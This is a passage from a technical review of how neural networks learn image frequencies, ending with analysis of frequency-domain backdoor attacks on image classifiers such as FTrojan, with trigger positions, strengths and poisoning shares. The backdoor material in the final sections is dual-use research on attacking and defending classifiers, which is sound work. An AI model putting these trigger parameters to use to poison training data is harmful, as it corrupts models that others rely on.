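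Most modern CNNs use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and whose sharp corner gives it more high-frequency content than tanh. Rahaman and colleagues showed that the Fourier transform of a ReLU network falls as a power of the frequency k rather than exponentially. With d inputs, it falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction, but can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in a few. The size of the weights limits how strong the high frequencies can be, and training increases the weights only gradually. When Rahaman and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies deteriorated sooner than the low ones, which suggests that expressing them requires more precise weights.

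The order depends on the training method as well as on the problem. Xu and colleagues used a network and the Jacobi method to solve Poisson's equation, −u″ = g, for an unknown function u. The Jacobi method is a classical way to solve equations on a grid by repeatedly updating each value from its neighbours. It removed high-frequency errors first, while the network removed low-frequency errors first, even though the network's loss contained the slope of the solution, which weights an error at frequency k in proportion to k². Xu and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the network for the low frequencies and the Jacobi method for the rest.

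### What the general theorems prove

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, extended the argument to networks with any number of layers and inputs. Let L be the mean squared error and $L_\eta^+$ the part of it that comes from frequencies above a cutoff η. They prove that early in training

$$\frac{|dL_\eta^+/dt|}{|dL/dt|}\le C\,\eta^{-m}$$

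As the cutoff frequency η rises, the share of the change in loss that comes from frequencies above it falls at least as fast as η⁻ᵐ. The exponent m can be as large as 2s − 1, where s is roughly the number of derivatives that the activation function, the target and the density of the data all have. If s = 3, doubling the cutoff can reduce the upper bound on this share by a factor of 32.

For the middle of training, the bound applies to any period in which the squared error at least halves. It has an extra factor, the square root of the period's length, and m can be at most s − 1. A similar bound without that factor holds for the whole of training if the weights converge to a well-behaved minimum with zero error.

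The proofs assume weights that stay bounded, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a loss averaged over the full distribution of inputs rather than a finite training set. They cover mean squared error and some similar losses, but not cross-entropy. ReLU has s = 1, so only the early bound for squared error applies, with m = 1.

The constant C is also unspecified and can be large. The theorems show that sufficiently high frequencies contribute little to the change in loss, but they do not rank two particular frequencies, such as 3 and 5, so evidence for that ranking has to come from the experiments.

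Another approach, the neural tangent kernel, lets us calculate how fast the error shrinks. In extremely wide networks, each weight barely moves during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. The error then splits into independent components, and each step of gradient descent with step size ε multiplies component i by $1-\varepsilon\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the architecture and the training inputs. Basri and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. In this case the components are sine and cosine waves, and the eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles around the circle falls roughly as 1/k², so the training time grows as k². If each step removes 4% of the error in one wave, it removes about 1% for a wave with twice as many cycles. Reducing the error to 5% of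 its initial value then takes about 73 steps for the first wave and 298 for the second.

They tested this on two-layer networks and deeper ones, including a residual network with ten hidden layers. The time to reach a 5% error grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, close to the predicted 2. These tests used points on a circle rather than images, and the rate varies with the setting. The eigenvalues fall as a power of k for ReLU but exponentially for smooth activations such as tanh, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) describes learning speed as falling only as about 1/k.

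### Parity and random labels

If networks favour low response frequencies, they should do badly on rules that consist mostly of high ones. Xu and colleagues tested the parity function, which multiplies d inputs that are each −1 or 1:

$$f(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}x_j$$

The parity of a set of inputs, each 1 or −1, is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. Changing any single input flips the output, and *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why parity is a high-frequency function. Its Fourier transform is zero at the lowest frequency and largest at the highest frequency these inputs can show, where the wave completes half a cycle between −1 and 1 along every axis.

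With d = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs. Xu and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 200 of them, chosen at random. After training, the Fourier transform of the network's outputs on those 200 inputs was quite different from that of the true function at almost all frequencies.

They attribute this failure to aliasing, in which a fast wave looks slow because there are too few samples. For example, eight evenly spaced samples of a wave with seven cycles match those of an upside-down wave with one cycle. Aliasing gives the 200 training points false low frequencies, which the network fits first. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the labels' power along the directions they examined was at low frequencies, where the transform of the training set closely matched that of the full data. Aliasing does little harm at these frequencies, which the networks also recovered on test images.

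The abstract extends this explanation to data with random labels, but the paper's experiments on generalisation use only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and parity. A network trained on random labels has poor accuracy on new images because there is no rule to discover, so frequency isn't needed to explain it. Rahaman and colleagues point out that independent random noise has, on average, equal strength at all frequencies. Random labels therefore contain a lot of high-frequency content, and the frequency principle predicts that a network will take longer to fit them than to fit real classes.

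Several experiments are consistent with this prediction. Basri and colleagues trained a CNN on MNIST after randomly changing half of the labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose at first, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. However, they did not measure response frequency in this experiment. A simpler explanation may be that correctly labelled images of a digit all push the weights in similar directions, while the network has to learn each wrong label separately.

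Rahaman and colleagues tested frequency more directly by adding a wave, $\beta\sin(k\|x\|)$, to the labels of two MNIST classes, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. Low-frequency waves made the network worse at predicting the true labels, but high-frequency waves hardly affected its best performance, which came early in training, before it had fitted them. Xu and colleagues object that adding noise contaminates the labels, so the experiment is not a test of MNIST itself. The experiment is still useful evidence about noisy labels, because the frequency of the added noise is known.

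In a similar example from the companion paper, Xu and colleagues trained a network on 300 points sampled from a rounded version of sin(x), with random noise added. The error on noise-free test points was lowest when the network had fitted the main wave, and rose afterwards as it fitted the noise. This is one reason stopping training early often improves results on new data.

### When the order weakens

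The size of the starting weights strongly affects what a network learns. Xu and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a staircase, the function y = x rounded to multiples of 0.5. They drew the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 10. Both versions fitted the training points, but the one with large weights fluctuated wildly between them. Large weights create rapid fluctuations before training begins, and the data cannot remove those that are too fast for the training points to reveal. With large weights, it was also difficult to see a clear order in which the network learned frequencies. The formula for a tanh neuron helps explain this. The component at frequency 1 is 23 times as strong as the one at frequency 2 when w = 0.5, but only about twice as strong when w = 10.

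*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the bias disappears when a network uses a "Hat" function, a triangular bump, instead of ReLU. The Hat function's spectrum falls as fast as ReLU's at high frequencies but is nearly flat at low ones. The bias seems to depend on how the activation function's spectrum changes over the frequencies in the target, not just on how fast it eventually decays.

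The order also has a real exception. Basri and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks without the added constants b cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards when the inputs lie on a circle. Such a network can learn a wave with 4 cycles but not one with 3. With the constants, which most networks include, it learns odd and even frequencies at similar rates.

Engineers who need high frequencies, for example to solve physical equations, have developed ways to make networks learn them faster. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, supply the network with ready-made waves of many frequencies and let it learn how strongly to use each. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists other methods, including losses that also depend on a function's derivatives, and starting weights chosen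 with frequency in mind. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) attributes the bias toward low frequencies to the combined effect of the architecture, the starting weights and gradient descent, which is consistent with there being several ways to change it.

Ghosh and colleagues had the opposite aim of finding smooth solutions to a physics problem. Networks with smooth activations gave better results than ReLU networks. In theory, the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, should weaken the preference for smooth functions compared with plain gradient descent. They saw no such weakening in their runs, which used small steps and smooth activations.

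The arrangement of the data can also make a high frequency easy to learn. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped curve with L petals and trained networks to reproduce waves that oscillated along it. The more petals the flower had, the weaker the preference for low frequencies became. At position z along the curve, the distance from the centre is

$$R(z)=1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi Lz)$$

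With 20 petals, the target sin(2π·20z) oscillates 20 times along the curve. But it equals 2(R − 1), so a network given both coordinates only needs to measure the distance from the centre, R, which varies slowly across the plane. Images also occupy a small and complicated part of the space of all pixel values, so a label that changes rapidly along one path through the images may still follow from a smooth rule in the full space.

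A network's own layers can simplify the rule in a similar way. In *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, Xu and Zhou (2020) removed convolutional layers from a ResNet-18 to make networks of different depths, then trained them on CIFAR-10. They applied the label-averaging method to the values entering the last two layers, treating these values as the inputs. Before training, the labels varied more rapidly with these values in deeper networks. During training, this relationship between values and labels shifted towards low frequencies faster in the deeper networks, which also needed fewer epochs to learn. The earlier layers can therefore turn a rule with a high response frequency in terms of pixels into a low-frequency one for the final layers.

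### Why the principle does not support the trigger claim

The frequency principle also holds in networks without convolution, so it cannot support FTrojan's claim in the way the paper uses it. It provides no direct evidence about fine detail in images either.

Shuffling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way would illustrate the second point. The shuffle would destroy both the broad shapes and the fine detail, but the distance between any two images would stay the same. The low and high parts of the labels would therefore be identical to those of the original data, as would each image's position along the first principal component. A fully connected network would also learn in the same way, apart from chance differences in its starting weights, because nothing in its first layer depends on which pixels are neighbours. Exchanging the low and high image frequencies, as Ortiz-Jiménez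 and colleagues did, would also leave these distances unchanged.

Some networks do produce coarse detail before fine detail because of the frequency principle, which makes the two meanings of frequency easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a single photograph by predicting the brightness at each pixel from its two coordinates. For this network, response frequency and image frequency are the same, and with small starting weights the picture appeared as a blur that gradually sharpened. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* reports a related effect in a small network that generates images made of one slow and one fast wave. The network learned the slow wave quickly but had trouble learning the fast one.

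These results do not carry over to an image classifier, because its inputs are brightness values rather than positions. Convolution does not connect the two kinds of frequency either. Belis and colleagues note that its filters act on the frequencies of the image rather than those of the function the model computes. Testing whether CNNs learn coarse image content before fine detail therefore requires separate experiments. What the frequency principle predicts for a trigger depends on the response frequency of the rule that detects it.

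## Which image frequencies are learned first, and which serve memorisation

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether a CNN learns coarse image content before fine detail. As a network trained, they checked how many blurred copies of its training images it could classify. They then repeated the test with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

### True and shuffled labels

Earlier research had found that large networks can fit even random labels. If a network can memorise every training image, it is unclear why it should learn anything that also works on new images. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that networks use frequencies differently when the labels are correct than when they are random. With correct labels, the network learns low frequencies first, then gradually adds high ones to improve its accuracy. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the low frequencies, so the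 network has to memorise individual images and treats all frequencies alike.

To test this, they trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with shuffled labels. During training, they low-pass filtered the training images at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16 and recorded how often each network predicted the label it was trained on. The first network trained for 100 epochs, and the second needed 300 to reach a similar accuracy on its unfiltered training images.

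The clearest difference was at r = 4, which keeps 49 of the 1,024 coefficients and leaves a strongly blurred image. After one epoch, the network with true labels classified about 40% of these images correctly. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing from them, even by the end of training. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the shuffled-label network "does not have a preference" between low and high frequencies.

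The curves support only part of this conclusion. A network that relied only on the 49 lowest coefficients would give the same answers before and after filtering, so memorisation must have required higher frequencies as well. But a network would fail on blurred images whether it relied more on high frequencies or needed the complete image. Distinguishing these cases would require matching curves for high-pass filtered images, which Wang, Wu and colleagues did not plot. Another passage in their paper links memorisation specifically to high frequencies, which does not fit well with equal treatment of frequencies.

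Memorising networks also appear to pick up some general structure from the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that training on random labels aligns the principal components of a network's weights with those of the images, in both convolutional and fully connected networks. Networks first trained on random labels then learned new data faster than networks starting from scratch, even after allowing for simple effects such as the size of the weights. The alignment suggests that the distribution of variance in the images affects a memorising network. It does not establish a preference for low frequencies, because the strongest components do not necessarily get the largest weights.

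### Training methods that change the balance

Wang, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of curves to compare common training methods. Mix-up, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training but made the network use high frequencies much more. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made little difference. Larger batches made networks less dependent on high frequencies and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

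Adversarial training made the network largely insensitive to frequencies beyond a radius of 12 or 16. It also lowered accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test results. But the adversarially trained network did respond to frequencies beyond a radius of 4, which the ordinary network mostly ignored. Many of these are middle frequencies, so adversarial training may have made the network more sensitive to middle frequencies as well as less sensitive to high ones.

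Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values batch by batch, helped the network use both low and high frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that it evens out signals of different strengths, so that the network picks up weak high-frequency signals sooner. If so, it should help less when the images contain only low frequencies. When they trained networks on low-pass filtered images, the benefit shrank as the filter removed more of the high frequencies. Their explanation matters for faint triggers, but the test did not isolate how batch normalisation affects any particular high-frequency signal.

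The finding on mix-up may depend on which frequencies count as "high". In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang found that mix-up mainly increased the use of middle frequencies. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.5% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 test images filtered to keep only frequencies within a radius of 12, but lowered it from 15.9% to 13.4% on images filtered to keep only frequencies outside that radius.

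Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, studied the filters instead. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout, the filters' high-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value. It grew to 2.4 times with strong weight decay and 2.6 times with dropout. The network with weight decay performed better on low-resolution images but worse on images with random noise. However, weight decay shrinks filters in general, and Lu's measure does not compare high-frequency with low-frequency energy, so some of the difference may come from the filters' overall size.

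### Labels, variance or the network

Low frequencies differ from high ones in several ways at once, so there are at least three possible reasons why a network might learn them first. Each predicts that a different change would alter the order:

| Possible reason | What should change the order |
|---|---|
| Low frequencies predict the labels better | Moving the information about the class to other frequencies |
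| Low frequencies vary more between images | Giving all frequencies the same variance |
| The network itself favours low frequencies | Using a different architecture |

Wang, Wu and colleagues favour the first reason. They argue that using low frequencies lowers the loss fastest early in training, and point out that networks trained on low frequencies perform better on whole images.

Lin and colleagues tracked the frequencies of the input gradient to see which image frequencies a network responds to at each stage of training. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient's peak moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180.

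They then used filters to add high-frequency energy to all the images. In one version of the data, every class had the same filters. In the other, each class had its own, so the added detail indicated the class. The table gives accuracy on test images from the same version, after removing all frequencies within the stated radius:

| Data | Accuracy above r = 10 (%) | Accuracy above r = 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
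| Original images | 43.2 | 14.3 |
| Same filters for every class | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Separate filters for each class | 79.0 | 42.4 |

Extra energy at high frequencies made the network better at using them only when that energy was linked to the labels. But the gradients in the first few epochs were similar for both altered versions and followed the spectrum of the images. Variance therefore seems to affect which frequencies a network reacts to first, while the labels affect which ones it ends up using.

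Lin and colleagues also trained a network on images that combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from a different class, labelled with the class of the second. The network still responded to low frequencies first, although they were now almost useless, since they only ruled out the first image's class. It began responding to high frequencies much earlier than usual, and it learned to use them. Given only the frequencies above r = 8 in ordinary test images, it classified 76.3% correctly, compared with 41.0% for a normally trained network. It did no better than guessing when given only the frequencies below r = 8.

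The network learned low frequencies first even when they hardly predicted the labels, which is evidence that the first reason is not a complete explanation. The low frequencies still had most of the variance, so this result doesn't show whether the network learned them first because of that variance or because of a built-in preference.

### Principal-component bias

In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) studied the effect of variance alone. Principal components are ordered by decreasing variance. If the statistics of the images are roughly the same at every position, the components are approximately Fourier waves, and in photographs those with the most variance have low frequencies.

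They proved that in a wide linear network with L layers, trained with squared error, the weight for component j early in training is approximately

$$w_j(t)\approx\lambda_j^{\,t}\,w_j(0)+(1-\lambda_j^{\,t})\,w_j^{\text{opt}},\qquad \lambda_j=1-\mu L d_j$$

after t steps of size μ. Here $d_j$ is proportional to the variance of the images along the component, and $w_j^{\text{opt}}$ is the best final weight. The labels affect that final weight but not how quickly the network approaches it.

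Suppose each step closes 4% of the remaining gap for a wave with one cycle. Closing 95% of the gap then takes about 73 steps. Under the inverse-square law, it takes about 19,000 steps for a wave with 16 cycles.

Whitening the images, or rescaling them so that every component has the same variance, provides the test missing from Lin and colleagues' experiments. Linear networks trained on whitened images learned all components at the same rate. Variance therefore fully explains why these linear networks otherwise learn low frequencies first, but most CNNs are not linear.

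Hacohen and Weinshall also trained two-layer linear networks on true and shuffled labels. On ordinary images, the networks learned shuffled labels more slowly than true ones, as in Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiment. On whitened images, they learned both at the same speed. In their explanation, shuffled labels require the network to use weak components, which it learns slowly, while true labels depend more on strong ones.

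Nonlinear CNNs were trained on labels constructed so that a linear rule could predict them from only the strongest 10, 50 or 500 components. The networks learned faster when the rule needed fewer components. It made little difference whether the labels resembled the true classes or came from a random shuffle. CNNs may therefore learn random labels slowly not just because the labels are arbitrary, but also because of where in the spectrum the information lies.

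Another experiment suggests that CNNs' early use of low frequencies can be temporary. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 networks on complete images and tested them on images reduced to a limited number of components. With only the first 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell, while with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising for longer. This may help explain why two results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 differ. Wang, Wu and colleagues' network correctly classified about 40% of the images filtered at r = 4 after one epoch, whereas Lin and colleagues' fully trained network correctly classified only 15.9%. The second figure comes from test images and different training settings, so the comparison is rough.

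Variance only partly explains the order in which nonlinear networks learn images. Different networks tend to learn the same images early and the same images late. Whitening CIFAR-10 reduced this agreement only modestly in VGG-19 networks overall, but by about half among the 20% of images they learned fastest. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that principal components matter most at the beginning of training and that other factors matter more later.

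One of these is the architecture. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) reports tests on artificial data sets, each with classes separated by a different Fourier wave. A simple linear rule could solve each one, but some CNNs did well only for certain waves. The paper identifies pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, as a major source of the difference. It also reports that these built-in preferences influence which features CNNs use on CIFAR-10. The preferences do not always favour low frequencies. Caro and colleagues found that small filters shifted linear networks towards high ones.

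### Frequency shortcuts

The order can also change when a class stands out at particular frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, created four artificial data sets by dividing the spectrum into four bands, from low to high. Each data set gave a different band, b, a special role:

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
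| C0 | All bands except b, plus a fixed pattern of eight diagonal waves |
| C1 | All bands except b |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | Only band b |

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and checked the networks' results for each class during the first 500 training steps. The networks learned class C3 first in all four data sets, even when its images contained only the highest frequency band. Class C0 generally came second. They conclude that networks first learn whatever distinguishes the classes most clearly, whether its frequency is low or high.

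The experiment shows that a class without any low frequencies can be the first one learned, but it does not show whether the network recognised the high frequencies. When b is the highest band, C3 is also the only class that lacks the three lower bands, so the network could identify it by their absence. C0 is closer to a backdoor, because its fixed pattern appears in one class and Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed those waves from the others. The networks still recognised C0 when only part of the pattern remained. Unlike a trigger, the pattern was in every image of its class and did not have to be faint.

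For photographs, they compared the average amplitude (the size of the Fourier coefficients) of each class at every frequency:

$$\mathrm{ADCS}^{c_i}(u,v)=\sum_{c_j\ne c_i}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_{c_i}(u,v)-E_{c_j}(u,v)\big)$$

Here $E_c(u,v)$ is the average amplitude for class c at frequency (u,v). With ten classes, a class whose average amplitude is higher than that of eight others and lower than that of the ninth scores 8 − 1 = 7. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds scored low almost everywhere. In tests on filtered images during the first 1,200 training steps, a ResNet-18 seemed to learn both classes early.

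The evidence for hummingbirds is weaker. It is the network's high recall, meaning that it correctly labelled a large share of the hummingbird images, but recall also rises if a network uses a label too often. Filtering removes energy from every image, which could make other classes look more like hummingbirds. The evidence for zebras is high precision, meaning that most of the images the network labelled as zebras were zebras.

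To find frequency shortcuts in trained networks, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most, filtered all the test images to leave only these, and counted how often the network still gave the label of that class:

| Network | Class | Images of the class given its label (%) | Other images given its label (%) |
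|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54 | 19 |
| ResNet-18, trained on restyled images | Siamese cat | 98 | 55 |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70 | 23 |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 70 | 42 |

The last column is the most relevant to backdoors. VGG16 labelled 42% of the other images "container ship" when only that class's frequencies were left in them, so a small set of frequencies can push a network towards one label even when no attacker has planted a trigger. Getting a trigger to work is harder, because the rest of the image is still there.

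The restyled images in the table had altered textures, meant to make the network rely on shape. Training on them weakened the zebra shortcut but created one for Siamese cats. Other ways of varying the training images also weakened some shortcuts but left others in place or strengthened them.

To test whether shortcuts transfer between networks, a vision transformer was shown images containing only the frequencies identified with the restyled ResNet-18. It recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships. Only the result for cats is clear evidence of transfer, because the ResNet-18 itself had recognised just 6% of the container ships from the same frequencies. A shortcut can also fail on new data. When shown horses in art, toys and other unusual styles, the networks classified almost none as zebras, the closest class available, which suggests that they had learned the stripes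 rather than the animal's shape.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) extended the search for frequency shortcuts to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The older method tests frequencies one by one, so it misses those that work only in combination. The new method tries random groups of frequencies, keeps the best, and searches within them at increasingly fine resolution. This takes about 220 hours for ImageNet, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method. On the ten-class subset, the new method found strong shortcuts for six classes, up from two with the older method.

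Both CNNs and transformers learned shortcuts on ImageNet. When the test images kept their textures, the models did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes, even if the images were blurred or noisy. They did worse on the shortcut classes than on the others when the test images were cartoons, paintings or other artistic versions. A shortcut can therefore help on new images that still contain it.

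The 2025 study counts a class as having a shortcut if the network recognises enough of its filtered images. It doesn't check whether filtered images from other classes get the same label, so some of the shortcuts it reports may be false. The strongest was for "window screen", where a ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the class's filtered images but only 66% of the originals. Filtering may make many pictures look like a mesh.

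### Amplitudes before phases

A Fourier coefficient records a wave's strength, or amplitude, and its starting point, or phase. Combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph produces an image that looks to people like a noisy bird. They see the bird because phases determine how the waves line up to form edges.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) examined whether networks learn to use amplitudes or phases first. They trained a small fully connected network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on both normal patches and patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first, the network did about equally well on both, so it must have been using amplitudes. Later it got worse on the swapped patches, which shows that it had begun to use phases.

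To find out how hard phases are to learn, they studied a single artificial neuron that has to distinguish two kinds of random input with N values each. The two kinds have the same averages and correlations between pairs of values, and differ only in the distribution of the phase at one frequency. Both are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, as whitened images do. Each training step uses a new example.

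A neuron with random starting weights has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt N$ with the waves it needs to find. Because the averages and pairwise correlations are identical, the first useful term in the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, about $1/N^2$, so the loss is almost flat where the neuron starts. Ricci and colleagues proved that the neuron learns essentially nothing from far fewer than $N^3$ examples, and starts to find the right waves with well over $N^3\log^2N$. For a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, $N = 1024$ and $N^3$ is about a billion, but the theorem gives only how the required number of examples grows with $N$, not its exact value.

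Real networks learn phases much faster than this. Ricci and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven spectrum of photographs. When they set all amplitudes in the texture patches to one, learning started much later. When they gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, learning started sooner than with flat amplitudes, even though the amplitudes did not help to tell the classes apart. They saw the same effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

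Ricci and colleagues' explanation is that the neuron first finds the few frequencies with the largest variance, and then the one among them that separates the classes. If the variance at the relevant frequency grows as $\sqrt N$, the useful term in the loss rises from about $1/N^2$ to $1/N$. The number of examples needed should then grow only slightly faster than $N$. They state this faster rate as a conjecture because they did not calculate the effect of random fluctuations during training.

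The speed-up occurs only if the useful frequency is among the strong ones, so it would not help a network learn a phase pattern in a weak, high-frequency band. FTrojan's trigger does not pose this problem, because it shifts the average value of a DCT coefficient in the altered images. Even a linear rule can detect such a shift, whereas Ricci and colleagues' two kinds of input have identical averages.

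### How a trigger changes the order

CNNs often learn low image frequencies first, but the order depends on the variance at each frequency, the architecture, and which frequencies separate the labels. The last factor matters most for which frequencies the network eventually uses. An attacker deliberately changes this factor by adding a trigger whose frequencies predict the chosen label in every altered image.

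In Lin and colleagues' mixed images, as in images with a high-frequency trigger, the high frequencies agreed with the label and the low ones did not. The network reacted to the low frequencies early in training, then learned to rely on the high ones. Lin and colleagues altered the entire training set, whereas a backdoor attack leaves most images unaltered. The low frequencies in those images still predict the correct labels, so the network has to learn the ordinary features as well as the trigger. The attack can succeed even if the network learns the trigger last, provided it does so before training ends.

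## Experiments with triggers placed in chosen frequency bands

Planting a trigger at a chosen image frequency directly tests whether a CNN can tie a label to that frequency. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this with FTrojan, and later attacks have varied the frequencies, the strength of the trigger, the number of altered images and the type of network.

### FTrojan's main results

Wang, Yao and colleagues altered 5% of the training images and labelled them all as class 8. The trigger changed the DCT coefficients at (15, 15) and (31, 31) in both colour channels, with a strength of 30 for small images and 50 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. For MNIST, they put the trigger in the single channel because the images are greyscale.

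| Data set | Network | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN, 2 convolutional layers | 99.40 | 99.36 | 99.94 |
| GTSRB (43 German traffic signs) | CNN, 6 convolutional layers | 97.20 | 96.63 | 99.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, 6 convolutional layers | 87.12 | 86.05 | 99.97 |
| ImageNet, 16 classes | ResNet-50 | 79.60 | 78.63 | 99.38 |
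| PubFig (faces of 60 people) | ResNet-50 | 89.50 | 88.62 | 99.83 |

The paper's main figures are an average success rate of 98.78% and an average loss of 0.56 points in clean accuracy. Averaging the rows above gives 99.67% and 0.71 points, but the differences are too small to matter here.

The attack worked with either coefficient alone, succeeding 97.9% to 99.9% of the time with only the middle-frequency one and 99.1% to 99.9% with only the high-frequency one. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, ran FTrojan on a different CNN, VGG19, and got a success rate of at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 with 3%, 5% or 10% of the images altered.

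The faint pattern succeeded more often than a visible one. In tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner, as in BadNets, succeeded on 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 85.0% of GTSRB images.

Success was somewhat lower, between 92% and 99%, when they put the trigger into the red, green and blue (RGB) channels instead of the two colour channels. They suggest this is because frequencies are "more messy" in RGB. A simpler explanation is that the RGB trigger was weaker. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios they report for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, its mean squared change to the pixels was only about a third as large.

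Success rates for the middle and high coefficients differed more in a harder test on CIFAR-10, in which the altered images kept their correct labels. Ordinary features already predict the label of such images, so the network is less likely to learn the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues used adversarial alterations to make those features less useful, and raised the trigger's strength to 50. The trigger then succeeded on 94.9% of test images when placed in the high coefficient alone, 53.3% in the middle one alone, and 97.7% in both.

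### Success at each frequency

They also moved the trigger to nine other positions, keeping its strength at 30. Every position in this table therefore gets the same total change in pixel values, up to rounding:

| DCT position | GTSRB success (%) | GTSRB clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 success (%) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 81.5 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| (4, 4) | 44.7 | 94.8 | 70.9 | 84.6 |
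| (8, 8) | 77.1 | 95.8 | 13.7 | 82.8 |
| (8, 20) | 94.6 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 85.5 |
| (12, 12) | 96.7 | 97.1 | 90.4 | 86.4 |
| (12, 16) | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.4 | 87.0 |
| (20, 20) | 95.2 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 86.0 |
| (24, 24) | 94.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 | 86.8 |
| (28, 28) | 98.7 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 87.0 |

The low-frequency triggers were the least successful here, even though CNNs often learn low image frequencies first. They also reduced clean accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10, triggers at the three lowest positions lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points, and those at other positions by at most 1.6. Both effects would make sense if the network could not easily distinguish the trigger from the ordinary content of photographs, which varies far more at low frequencies.

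Results among the low frequencies follow no consistent order. Position (8, 8) almost failed on CIFAR-10 but did fairly well on GTSRB, while (4, 4) was the worst on GTSRB. The paper reports one number per position and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so the general gap between low and high positions is more reliable than any single row.

Three other settings had clear thresholds:

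- **Strength.** Wang, Yao and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Success was high once the strength passed a certain level, which differed between the two.
- **Share of altered images.** They tried shares from 0.01% to 10%. On both data sets 1% was enough for a high success rate, and on CIFAR-10 so was 0.1%, or about 50 images.
- **Number of blocks.** An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 blocks. With the trigger in only four of them, chosen at random, success was 15.5% on ImageNet and 9.6% on PubFig. With nine blocks, it was 90.6% and 99.9%.

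The trigger therefore does not have to cover the whole image. But adding blocks also adds energy, so the test does not separate the effect of spreading the trigger from that of strengthening it. Clean accuracy on PubFig moved between 81% and 94% as the number of blocks changed, with no clear pattern, which gives an idea of the noise in these experiments.

### Triggers at low frequencies

Other attacks have used low frequencies with much more success. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, changed three DCT frequencies in the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. With 5% of the training images altered, the trigger succeeded on at least 99.7% of test images in all five data sets, which included CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a collection of celebrity faces. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was also fainter than FTrojan's, with about half the mean squared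 change to the pixels.

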